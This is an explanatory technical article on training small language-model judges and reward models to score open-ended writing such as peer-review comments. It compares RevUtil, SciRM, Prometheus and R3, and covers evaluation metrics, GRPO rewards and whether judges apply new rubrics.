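# Training cheap LLM judges and reward models to score open-ended writing, and how well they handle new rubrics

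## What does it take to score open-ended writing automatically?

Automatic writing evaluation is the use of software to grade texts such as student essays, short stories, summaries, and peer reviews of scientific papers. Programs have graded essays since the 1960s, at first from surface features such as length and punctuation. In the 2020s the work shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can read a text along with grading instructions and write a verdict. People use the scores to compare or monitor writing. Developers also use them to train other language models, which learn to write whatever earns a high score.

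A few companies own the strongest models, and anyone who grades with them must send each text to an outside service. Several research groups have instead trained small open models that a university can run on its own hardware. These typically have seven or eight billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights). A small grader is much more useful if it can apply criteria it wasn't trained on, because few kinds of writing have thousands of graded examples to train on.

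A program can't score open-ended writing by comparing it with one right answer, as it can with arithmetic, because two reviewers can write equally useful comments on a paper without sharing a sentence. Older metrics instead measure how closely a text resembles a reference text written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words and word sequences. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as near matches. In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, Jourdan, Hernandez and colleagues examined such metrics on revised passages from scientific papers and found that they mostly measure similarity, not whether a revision improved the text. A good revision keeps most of the original wording, so even an unrevised paragraph will look similar to the revised version.

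A rubric replaces the reference text with a description of quality. It lists criteria for an aspect, meaning one quality of the writing that gets its own score, and describes what each score means. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to grading with language models, borrows measurement theory's distinction between a concept and the indicators used to score it. "Useful feedback" is a concept, and two people can mean different things by it without noticing. A rubric commits both of them to one reading, but the score will not reflect anything the criteria leave out.

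### A worked example: one comment, scored for actionability

*The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) introduces RevUtil, a dataset built from the comments that reviewers list as weaknesses of machine-learning and language-processing papers. It rates comments from 1 to 5 on four aspects: actionability (can the authors act on the comment?), grounding and specificity (does it point to a particular part of the paper and say what is wrong there?), verifiability (does it support its claims?) and overall helpfulness. The actionability score depends on whether the comment states an action or leaves the authors to infer it, and on whether they would know how to carry it out.

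| Score | Action | How to carry it out | Example of such a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | An idea in the paper is not new |
| 2 | Implied | Vague | It is unclear whether a trend holds for other model architectures |
| 3 | Stated | Vague | The authors should address the lack of technical novelty |
| 4 | Implied | Concrete | Other researchers compare their results with baselines X and Y |
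| 5 | Stated | Concrete | What happens with evaluation metric X in place of Y? |

Concreteness counts for more than explicitness in this scheme, because authors can often guess an unstated action but cannot carry out a vague one.

*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) shows how two models applied this rubric to the same review comment. The reviewer noted that a paper's evaluation datasets all require short outputs, either classification or question answering, and called this "a slightly limited setting for the claims". The comment's gold label, the reference score researchers use to check a grader, is 1.

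Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model that Alibaba released in 2024, gave the comment a 3. Its written reasoning starts sensibly, noting that the comment identifies a limitation and that the authors might infer that they need a wider range of datasets. It then notes that the comment lacks explicit instructions and concludes that the comment is moderately actionable. But the rubric requires a stated action for a 3, and the model had just found none. The model seems to have used 3 as the middle of a generic five-point scale and ignored the rubric's description of that score. Şahinuç and colleagues then trained the same model as a grader, which they call SciRM. The trained model gave the comment a 1, reasoning that it offers no concrete solution and leaves the authors to work out how to expand their datasets.

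The gold label is debatable. A comment scores 2 if authors can infer an action from it but the action lacks detail, and the reasoning of both models describes something close to that. Sadallah and colleagues print a very similar comment, which complains that the number of baselines "is a bit small", with a score of 2 because the authors can infer that they should add more.

It is also unclear whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the 1 in the example. People labelled one part of RevUtil, and GPT-4o labelled a larger part with 10,000 comments per aspect, 1,000 of which are set aside for testing. *RevUtil_human*, the listing of the human-labelled part on the data-hosting site Hugging Face, has 1,432 comments for actionability. Adding the other 9,000 machine-labelled comments gives 10,432, exactly the number of actionability items on which Şahinuç and colleagues train. The totals also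 match for grounding and helpfulness. The 1,000 test labels for each of these aspects are therefore probably GPT-4o's, and the 1 in the example may be too. This matters because GPT-4o tends to err towards low scores. In a small sample of comments where its actionability score was far from the human majority, Sadallah and colleagues found that it had scored lower than people in 90% of cases, often because it treated a reviewer's question as vague.

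### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model is any model whose scores serve to rank texts or to train another model (the policy model, in the jargon of the field). The classic form is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no explanation. Developers usually train it on pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives texts A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

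$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 1 between the rewards means a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 3.2 has no fixed meaning comparable to "stated but vague". The criteria are implicit in the weights. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *R3* that a reader cannot tell whether the score reflects helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some blend of them. A user also cannot switch to a new criterion without retraining the model.

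A prompted judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its input, like Qwen2.5 in the example. Prompted judges are normally rubric-conditioned, meaning the rubric is part of the input, so a user can change the criteria by editing a paragraph. The model may not follow the new criteria, as the score of 3 in the example showed.

A trained generative judge takes the same sort of input, but its developers have adjusted its weights for grading. It usually writes a reasoning trace before giving a score. When developers use its scores to rank outputs or train a policy model, the judge is a generative reward model. One example is SciRM, whose input contains the task, the criteria with the meaning of each score, and a graded example for every possible score.

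A judge can either grade one text on a scale, which is called pointwise scoring, or choose the better of two, which is called pairwise scoring. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of machine-written review feedback, uses both. With one prompt, the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, with each level described. With another, it chooses the more actionable of two pieces of a review, and ties are not allowed. A forced choice is convenient for ranking, but it produces a winner even when both comments are useless. A reviewer who wants to know whether a comment is ready to send therefore needs a pointwise score. Anugraha and colleagues list a third format, binary judgement, in which the judge answers true or false, but this amounts to pointwise scoring on a two-step scale.

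### How a language model becomes a judge

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, each containing a text and usually a rubric, together with the verdicts that they would like the model to write. They then adjust the weights $\theta$ to make those verdicts more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a verdict made up of the tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$, training minimises the loss

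$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(v_k \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{k-1}\right)$$

averaged over all the examples, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token given everything before it. A verdict may be a bare score or a rationale followed by a score. Sadallah and colleagues tried both and found that rationales brought small and inconsistent gains in accuracy, though they do give a reviewer something to act on.

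Thousands of verdicts are expensive to collect from people, so many groups use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce verdicts written by a stronger one. RevUtil, for example, contains 10,000 GPT-4o labels per aspect. For each label, GPT-4o received the definition of the aspect and, on the five-point scales, 25 graded examples, five for every score. Anugraha and colleagues distil whole reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and discard every trace that ends in a wrong score. A model trained by distillation tends to pick up the stronger model's habits along with its skill. If GPT-4o marks questions down as vague, a model trained on its labels is likely to do the same.

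Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed for training. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, the setting in SciRM, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 weights, or 3% of the number in $W$.

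Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a given text. Reinforcement learning asks less of the data, because the model writes its own reasoning and training needs only a way to reward the result. Şahinuç and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and a rule gives each output a reward $r_i$. The advantage of output $i$ measures how much better it did than its own group:

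$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those in outputs with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

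SciRM's training samples four outputs per item. For example, the four scores for the comment about short outputs might be 1, 3, 2 and 3, of which only one is correct. If a correct score gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct output then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four had been wrong, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the item. The actual reward is more finely graded, and a second round of GRPO rewards the model for re-examining its own reasoning.

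### How researchers judge the judges

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the judge's score exactly matches the reference score. It is easy to interpret, but it can make a judge look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. In one test by Şahinuç and colleagues, the judge decides whether two assessments of a paper's novelty reach the same verdict. They do in 56 of the 76 pairs, so a program that always answers "same" is right 74% of the time. A judge that does not beat this majority-class baseline has not shown that it can do the task.

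The usual remedy is F1, which combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's "same" answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of matching pairs that it finds. The program that always answers "same" still gets an F1 of 0.85 for "same", because it finds every matching pair, but it gets 0 for "different". Readers therefore need to know which class an F1 score describes, or how the researchers averaged over the classes, to interpret it.

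On a five-point scale, neither measure distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. Quadratic-weighted kappa does, because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so scoring a 1 as a 3 is penalised four times as heavily as scoring it as a 2. It also corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that always gives the same score gets 0. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how closely the judge's ordering of the texts matches the reference ordering. A judge that scores everything one point too low has perfect rank correlation and an accuracy of zero. That error is harmless when ranking texts but matters when telling a reviewer that a comment is good enough.

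All of these numbers should be compared with how well people agree, because people disagree too. Three annotators scored each comment in the human part of RevUtil. All three gave the same actionability score to 444 of 1,432 comments, and three different scores to 224. One comment, a complaint that a paper does not clearly explain its architecture, got high marks from two annotators and a low one from the third. The average kappa between annotators was 0.61 for actionability and 0.44 for grounding. Ordinary reviewers would probably agree even less, since Sadallah and colleagues recruited 48 people for trial rounds, kept the two who best matched the authors' own labels, and added the paper's lead author as the third annotator.

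Against that standard, their best small judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels, reached a kappa of 0.51 with the annotators on actionability. Averaged over the four aspects, it scored 0.47 against people and 0.68 against held-out GPT-4o labels. Some of that gap comes from comments on which the annotators disagreed, but testing a model on labels from the same source as its training labels still overstates how good it is. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model averaged 0.25 against people, and GPT-4o, prompted without graded examples, averaged 0.37. Two judges that other groups had already trained to grade by whatever criteria they are given provide better evidence about new rubrics. Selene Mini, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.24 and Prometheus 2 averaged 0.14, so general training as a judge gave them no advantage over an ordinary chat model on these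 four rubrics. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that even high agreement with a reference metric covers only one aspect of validity, and that a proper evaluation also considers the consequences of using the scores.

### Four ways for a test to be new

Claims that a judge "generalises" can mean quite different things, depending on what changed between training and testing.

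The smallest change is a new text, such as a new comment, scored for an aspect and on a scale the judge has already seen in training. Nearly every test set contains new texts, but how similar they are to the training data varies. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) applies RevUtil's fine-tuned Llama judge to reviews written as running prose and to review sections other than the weaknesses. The judge's kappa of 0.51 was measured on the original kind of comment and may not hold for these other texts.

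A new aspect changes the criteria while the kind of text stays the same. Şahinuç and colleagues removed actionability and grounding from the training data and then tested on both. Training still exposed the model to both ideas, though not to their own scoring levels, because helpfulness stayed in the training data and its rubric defines a helpful comment as one that is actionable and grounded in a specific part of the paper.

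A new scoring scale changes the levels used to score the same aspect. Someone might reduce actionability to yes or no, expand it to ten points, or rewrite the rubric so that a 3 means what a 4 used to mean. This is a good test of whether a judge uses the level descriptions at all, because a model that has only learned to give thin comments a 1 will keep doing so. The SciRM study uses only 0–1 and 1–5 scales in both training and testing, so it doesn't test how well the model handles a new scale.

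A new task changes both the kind of text and the question the judge must answer. SciRM was tested on two such tasks. In one, it compared novelty assessments. In the other, it decided whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and whether the revision improved on the original. If a judge scores poorly on a new task, the cause could be the unfamiliar text or the unfamiliar criteria.

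## How can a small model learn to apply whatever rubric it is given?

Developers try to teach a judge to follow the rubric in its input by varying the rubric across training examples. This requires texts graded against many different rubrics, which would be expensive to collect from people.

### A thousand rubrics written by GPT-4

For *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write nearly all of the training data. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then gave GPT-4 four at a time and had it generate and paraphrase new ones until there were 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions of the kind a chatbot user might type. For each instruction, it wrote five responses, one for every score from 1 to 5, along with feedback justifying the score. The resulting dataset, the Feedback Collection, has 100,000 responses. Each is labelled with the score it was written to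 match, and nobody graded the responses afterwards. GPT-4 also wrote a second top-scoring response to each instruction, which the judge receives as a reference answer. The team then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat to write the feedback and then the score.

Their test set, FeedbackBench, comes from the same process. One part applies the 1,000 training rubrics to new instructions, and the other uses 50 new rubrics. The researchers measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.861 on familiar rubrics and 0.860 on new ones, compared with 0.441 and 0.450 for the same model before training. If FeedbackBench were a good test, these results would mean that a small judge can apply new rubrics as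 well as familiar ones.

A judge can evidently score well on a test with new rubrics without knowing the criteria. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributes, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge without any rubrics. It still reached a correlation of 0.745 on the part of FeedbackBench with new rubrics, compared with 0.847 for the version trained with rubrics and 0.743 for GPT-4. The judge probably did well without rubrics because of how GPT-4 built the data. Each instruction comes with only one rubric, so the same response never earns a 2 under one rubric and a 4 under another. The judge also gets a reference answer that shows what a 5 looks like. Removing that answer instead of the rubric lowered the correlation more, to 0.626.

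Prometheus did much worse on chatbot questions from other sources. Vicuna Bench and MT Bench each contain 80 questions, for which the team wrote rubrics by hand, and the responses come from real chatbots. The larger Prometheus had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's scores on both. Kim and colleagues suspect that the questions were too different from the training instructions, which are longer and more detailed. The responses also differ, since a weak chatbot's honest attempt may not resemble what GPT-4 thinks a 2 looks like. On Vicuna Bench, leaving out the rubric lowered the smaller Prometheus's correlation from 0.457 to 0.355. The rubric seems to matter more when the response itself gives fewer clues to its score.

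The same study trained another judge on 12 broad rubrics, such as readability and conciseness, using 30,000 examples from the FLASK dataset. On FeedbackBench's new rubrics it scored 0.454, hardly better than the untrained model. This fits the idea that a judge needs training on many rubrics, although Prometheus also had the advantage of training on instructions and responses like those in the test. On FLASK's own test questions, the judge trained on 12 rubrics instead outscored Prometheus, 0.517 to 0.467. A university that will always use the same criteria may do better to collect labels for those criteria than to use a general judge.

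### Prometheus 2 and the cost of a fixed format

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added pairwise scoring. Five responses to an instruction make ten possible pairs, so the existing data yielded 200,000 comparisons, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback on how the two responses in each pair differ. Training a single model on both formats made it worse at pointwise scoring than a model trained on that format alone. The team therefore trained one model on each format and merged them. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

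$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pointwise}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairwise}}$$

The larger version was built on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B with a variant of this formula. Its average correlation with GPT-4 was 0.625 after pointwise training, 0.595 after joint training and 0.670 after merging. Merging two models trained on the same format did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two formats.

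Prometheus 2 has two weaknesses as a judge of open-ended writing. First, it relies on a reference answer, which someone grading a short story doesn't have. When the researchers withheld the reference, the 7-billion-parameter version's correlation with human scores on FLASK responses fell from 0.545 to 0.425, though that was still better than the untrained Mistral model's 0.331. Second, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it handles only a 1–5 scale or a choice between two responses, and that open models trained on one or two formats lose the flexibility to use others, such as a ten-point scale or a checklist.

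### R3's seven steps

Anugraha and colleagues describe R3 as "rubric-agnostic", meaning that it is not tied to any particular rubric. It needs no reference answers, and it can give true-or-false verdicts as well as judgments in the two formats Prometheus 2 supports. It needs at most 14,000 carefully chosen training examples, compared with 300,000 for Prometheus 2.

The team gathered more than a million examples from 45 public sources, among them the Feedback Collection and its pairwise counterpart. The examples include chat responses ranked by preference, solutions to maths and coding problems, factual questions and classification tasks. Some datasets contained only correct answers, so the team took wrong ones from the other multiple-choice options or had GPT-4o mini write them.

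**Sampling for diversity.** Writing a reasoning trace for every example would have cost too much, so the team cut the pool to 20,000, with a quota for each dataset. An embedding model turned each example's instruction and input into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar examples have similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted each dataset into between three and ten groups. A quarter of the examples chosen from a group are those closest to its centre. The rest are chosen one at a time by maximal marginal relevance, a score that rewards an example for being typical of the group and penalises it for resembling one already chosen:

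$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = 0.5\,\mathrm{sim}(x, q) - 0.5\,\max_{r \in R}\,\mathrm{sim}(x, r)$$

Here $q$ is the centre of the group, $R$ is the set of examples already chosen, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to the centre and 0.9 to the closest example in $R$, while another has 0.6 and 0.3. The first scores −0.05 and the second 0.15, so the second is chosen even though it is less typical of the group.

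**Adding rubrics.** Pointwise examples keep their original rubric if they have one. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini writes one to suit the task, describing each score from 1 to 5. Pairwise and true-or-false examples use one of three stock rubrics, such as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2", which define the possible verdicts but give no criteria. The task description may name a quality to look for, such as factual accuracy. Later work trains judges to write their own rubrics.

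**Distilling the reasoning.** DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model released in January 2025, received each example with its rubric and wrote a reasoning trace, a short explanation and a score. About a fifth of the traces were repetitive or too long, and GPT-4.1 mini shortened any example whose output exceeded 4,096 tokens. The researchers rated the traces in about a hundred examples themselves on three-point scales, giving them an average of 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence.

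**Removing wrong verdicts.** Discarding the examples that DeepSeek-R1 scored wrongly left 13,772.

**Removing easy examples.** Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, then judged each remaining example five times without writing out its reasoning. If it was right every time, the team dropped the example as too easy to teach much. This left 3,949 examples.

The R3 models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on either the 14,000 or the 4,000 examples. Most are built on Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some runs updated all the weights and others used LoRA.

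The two filters also changed what the data was about, as the shares of three sources show.

| Stage | Examples | Two main maths and code sources | Feedback Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sampling | 20,000 | 30% | 13% |
| After removing wrong verdicts | 13,772 | 41% | 9% |
| After removing easy examples | 3,949 | 47% | 12% |

Filtering out wrong verdicts removed the largest share of the examples most like essay grading, in which a judge scores a single text. Based on the label counts that Anugraha and colleagues give for each stage, the filter kept about 80% of pairwise examples but only about 40% of these pointwise ones. A judge that guesses is right half the time when choosing between two responses, but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. The filter kept about a quarter of the texts labelled 3, the lowest share of any score, compared with nearly 60% of those labelled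 1. Many of the removed examples were probably borderline cases on which competent graders would differ, and a judge of writing needs practice on those.

As a result, only about 2,200 of the 14,000 examples (16%) are pointwise and so include a description of each score. More than half of these come from the Feedback Collection. The other 84% train the model to choose the better response or spot a wrong answer, and their rubrics contain little detail.

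### What the ablations show

Anugraha and colleagues ran their ablations on the 14-billion-parameter model, using LoRA and the 14,000-example set. Their main test was RM-Bench, in which the judge chooses the better of two responses in chat, maths, code or safety. They also used RewardBench, a similar collection of pairs, and a version of BBH that turns reasoning puzzles into true-or-false questions. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts.

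| Version of the 14B model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.5 | 88.7 | 91.8 |
| Full R3 training | 83.5 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| Random instead of diverse sampling | 77.0 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| No rubric | 76.3 | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| No reasoning trace | 71.2 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| No short explanation | 83.1 | 90.2 | 91.7 |

Full training raised the RM-Bench score by only 2 points over the untrained model, whose score in the first row comes from a different table in the paper. Training without the rubric gave a score 7 points below the full version, and training without the reasoning trace gave one 12 points below. These two versions and the one without diverse sampling all did worse than no training at all, so the ablations mostly show how fine-tuning can damage a model that was already a good judge.

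The result for reasoning is the easiest to explain, because Qwen3 already writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training it on verdicts alone teaches it to stop doing so. Leaving out the short explanation that follows the reasoning trace made almost no difference, presumably because the reasoning has already determined the score by then. Anugraha and colleagues keep the explanation for people who read the verdicts.

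The drop without rubrics is harder to interpret. RM-Bench is a pairwise test, so the rubric the model normally sees there is one of the stock wordings with no criteria. Removing it can hardly have taken away a standard for judging. The loss may come partly from a mismatch between the training and test prompts, or from the model no longer being told exactly which verdicts it may give. To find out whether R3 uses written criteria, the researchers would need to run the same ablation on pointwise tests with a real rubric for each text.

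Random sampling lowered the score by 6.5 points, which supports using clusters and quotas to choose examples. Other runs also suggest that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Fine-tuning on half of the 14,000 examples gave 75.6 on RM-Bench, while the filtered set of 4,000 gave 84.2, slightly better than all 14,000. Whether the smaller set is enough depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that does not reason at length by default, rose only from 58.9 to 61.4 with 4,000 examples and LoRA. Reaching 75.2 required the larger set and full fine-tuning.

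The team also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct verdicts, but kept supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's RM-Bench score from 83.5 to 83.8 and took about 112 GPU-hours instead of 8.

### Is R3 really rubric-agnostic?

The results for individual tests are mixed. FeedbackBench and the coherence column below use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that gets closer to 1 as the judge puts more pairs of texts in the same order as the reference scores. The coherence and faithfulness columns come from XSUM, a set of news summaries that people have labelled. A summary is faithful if it says nothing that the article doesn't support.

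| Judge | FeedbackBench (tau) | XSUM coherence (tau) | XSUM faithfulness (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.79 | 0.12 | 60.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.67 | 0.17 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| R3 on Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.26 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 0.67 | 0.31 | 70.2 | 81.5 |
| R3 on Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 68.5 | 84.0 |

Prometheus 2 leads on FeedbackBench but trails on nearly every other benchmark. On BBH it is right 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that it has specialised in the kind of data found in FeedbackBench, which is surely right, because its training data came from the same process. The Qwen3 versions of R3 score 0.68 to 0.72 on FeedbackBench. The R3 models had some of the same advantage, since about a tenth of their training examples came from the Feedback Collection, but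 they gained little from it. In another table in the paper, the 4-billion-parameter R3 scores 0.63, below the untrained model.

A higher score on FeedbackBench may not mean a better judge. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 0.62, below the 0.66 of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The labels record what GPT-4 was aiming for in 2023, and a more capable judge may have good reason to disagree with them. Prometheus 2 scored highest and Selene Mini came second with 0.78, but neither had beaten an ordinary chat model on the peer-review rubrics of Sadallah and colleagues, which people had written for a real task.

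R3's training made some judges less accurate on the faithfulness test. Qwen3-4B fell from 75.9% to 66.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 72.5% to 65.8%. Anugraha and colleagues stress that every R3 model beats DeepSeek-R1 and Prometheus 2 on this test, but three of the untrained Qwen3 models beat every R3 model. Training did help weaker judges, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 57.3% to 67.5%. All six R3 models finished between 64% and 69%. One possible reason is that they learned their reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is only 60.4% accurate here. The filter removed DeepSeek-R1's wrong verdicts from the training data, but a way of reasoning that works on maths problems could still mislead a model checking a summary.

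Coherence is closer to what a writing teacher would grade, and the trained Qwen3 models did improve on it, though a tau of 0.26 or 0.33 is weak agreement. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the best coherence score in the comparison before training, at 0.46, but fell to 0.36 afterward.

Ideally, researchers would test transfer to new rubrics by comparing a judge's accuracy on similar texts with rubrics it has seen and rubrics it hasn't. R3 has no such comparison. Anugraha and colleagues explain that the rubrics and prompts are specific to each example and do not overlap between training and testing, so every test item requires generalisation and there is no "seen-rubric" subset as a baseline. This design can show how well a judge performs with new rubrics, but not how much accuracy it loses because they are new, or whether it would have given the same scores without reading them.

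The claim that every test rubric is new also needs qualifying. R3's standard prompts include stock wordings for pairwise and true-or-false verdicts, and the team formatted the test items with those prompts. In four of the six benchmarks, then, the model apparently gets a new question with a rubric it has already seen thousands of times. Only the pointwise tests require it to apply new descriptions of what each score means. One of these is FeedbackBench, where Prometheus could do well without a rubric. The others are the coherence and relevance ratings of news summaries, and R3's pool already included SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries.

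Neither the Prometheus studies nor R3 report the more telling test of rewriting a rubric so that the same text deserves a different score.

Very little of R3's test suite is open-ended writing. It contains no essays, stories or peer reviews, and the closest material is news summaries and chatbot responses. BBH, MMLU-STEM (a set of science and maths questions) and the maths and code sections of RM-Bench all have right answers. On RM-Bench, training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 88.0% to 93.8% in maths and from 70.7% to 79.1% in code, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.4% on chat. The smaller Qwen3 models improved on chat by 4 to 6 points.

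*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, has not filled this gap. It expanded the recipe to 100,000 examples in 72 languages, using GPT-4.1 to write the missing rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the teacher. The team translated instructions and rubrics into the language of each example and kept the example only if the teacher reached the right verdict in all three set-ups: everything in English, a translated prompt with English reasoning, and everything in the other language. They then dropped the examples that a smaller version of the teacher could reliably solve. Training on the rest from easiest to hardest worked best. The training data covers chat preferences, general knowledge, maths, code and safety, and the judge was tested on much the same areas, so the study offers little evidence about new criteria for writing, though it offers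 a good deal about new languages.

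## How does preference optimisation followed by reasoning refinement work?

SciRM, the grader that gave a 1 to the review comment about short outputs, learned to grade by trial and error, whereas R3 learned by copying the reasoning of a stronger model. Şahinuç and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two stages of GRPO. The first stage rewards the model for giving the right score and produces SciRM. The second rewards it for reaching the right score after going back over the criteria and its own reasoning, and produces SciRM-Ref.

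On their project page, Şahinuç and colleagues describe the first stage as optimising "scientific writing evaluation preferences". These "preferences" are the evaluation standards written in the prompt. In most language model research, preference optimisation means training on pairs of texts in which someone has marked the better one, as with the Bradley–Terry formula. Here, each training example contains one item to grade and one gold score, and neither stage uses a pairwise loss.

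The team also calls the criteria and scale a "constitution", a term from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method in which a model learns a fixed list of principles during training. SciRM instead receives its constitution in its input, both in training and in use, so a user can replace it.

### What the model reads

Şahinuç and colleagues write the input as $x = (q, c, e)$, where $q$ is a query, $c$ is the criteria with their scale, and $e$ is the graded examples. The output is $y = (j, s)$, a justification followed by a score.

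The query is worded as an assignment for the writer, and the text being graded appears as the answer. For actionability, the query asks for a review comment with clear and concrete actions. The same format works for quite different kinds of grading. To compare two assessments of a paper's novelty, the query asks for two assessments that reach the same verdict, and the pair counts as a single answer. A new task therefore needs no change to the model or the input format, but somebody has to write the criteria and find a graded example for every score. *SciRM 7B*, the published model's card, strongly recommends clear criteria and the original system prompt because the two models are "not complete reasoning models".

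The training set has 58,712 items. About 85% come from RevUtil, the dataset of review comments. The rest concern related-work sections, which discuss earlier research. For these, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about three aspects: whether a sentence citing a paper is consistent with that paper, whether the section relates the new work to earlier work in the way requested, and whether it keeps doing so from paragraph to paragraph. The other five aspects come from RevUtil. Two of them cover verifiability, which the team splits into whether a comment makes a claim and, if it does, how well the reviewer supports it.

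Eight aspects is far fewer than the 1,000 rubrics in the Prometheus data, and fewer than the 12 broad rubrics from which another of Kim and colleagues' judges learned almost nothing about new ones. But RevUtil rates the same comments on several aspects, where the Prometheus data had only one rubric per response, so a model often has to use the aspect named in the prompt to score correctly. For example, a reviewer's remark that a number of the paper's claims need more in-depth analysis earns a 3 for actionability, because it states an action but only vaguely, and a 1 for verifiability, because it gives no reason for the opinion.

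This forces the model to identify which aspect it is scoring, but not to use the description of each score level. The eight aspects recur thousands of times with the same wording, so the model could learn what a score of 3 means for each one.

### Stage one: a reward for the right score

A short program computes the reward by looking for a number between the score tags and comparing it with the gold score. The content of the justification doesn't affect the reward.

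| What the model wrote as its score | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing the program can find, because the tags are missing or broken | −0.5 |
| Something that isn't a number | 0 |
| A number that is not on the scale | 0.25 |
| A score on the scale, but the wrong one | 0.5 |
| The gold score | 1.5 |

For the earlier comment with a gold label of 1, the model samples the scores 1, 3, 2 and 3, which earn rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct output gets an advantage of (1.5 − 0.75)/0.43 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant that all four rewards share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between right and wrong. When a group contains only two kinds of output, the choice of reward values therefore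 doesn't affect the advantages, as long as the better output gets the higher reward.

The reward values start to matter when a group contains three or more kinds of output. Suppose the model gives one correct score, two wrong ones and one output with no score. The rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the correct output more likely and the output with no score less likely, and leaves the two wrong scores alone. If three outputs give wrong scores and the fourth gives none, each wrong score gets an advantage of +0.58, so training makes it more likely. This is useful early on, when the model still has to learn the output format. Once nearly every output is well formed, differences in reward depend almost entirely on whether the score is correct.

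From then on, the model learns about scoring from an item only if the item's four samples include both right and wrong scores. About 79% of groups are mixed in this way when the model is right one time in three, compared with 34% when it is right nine times in ten. Training therefore automatically concentrates on items the model is unsure about. R3's last filter had a similar effect because it discarded easy items.

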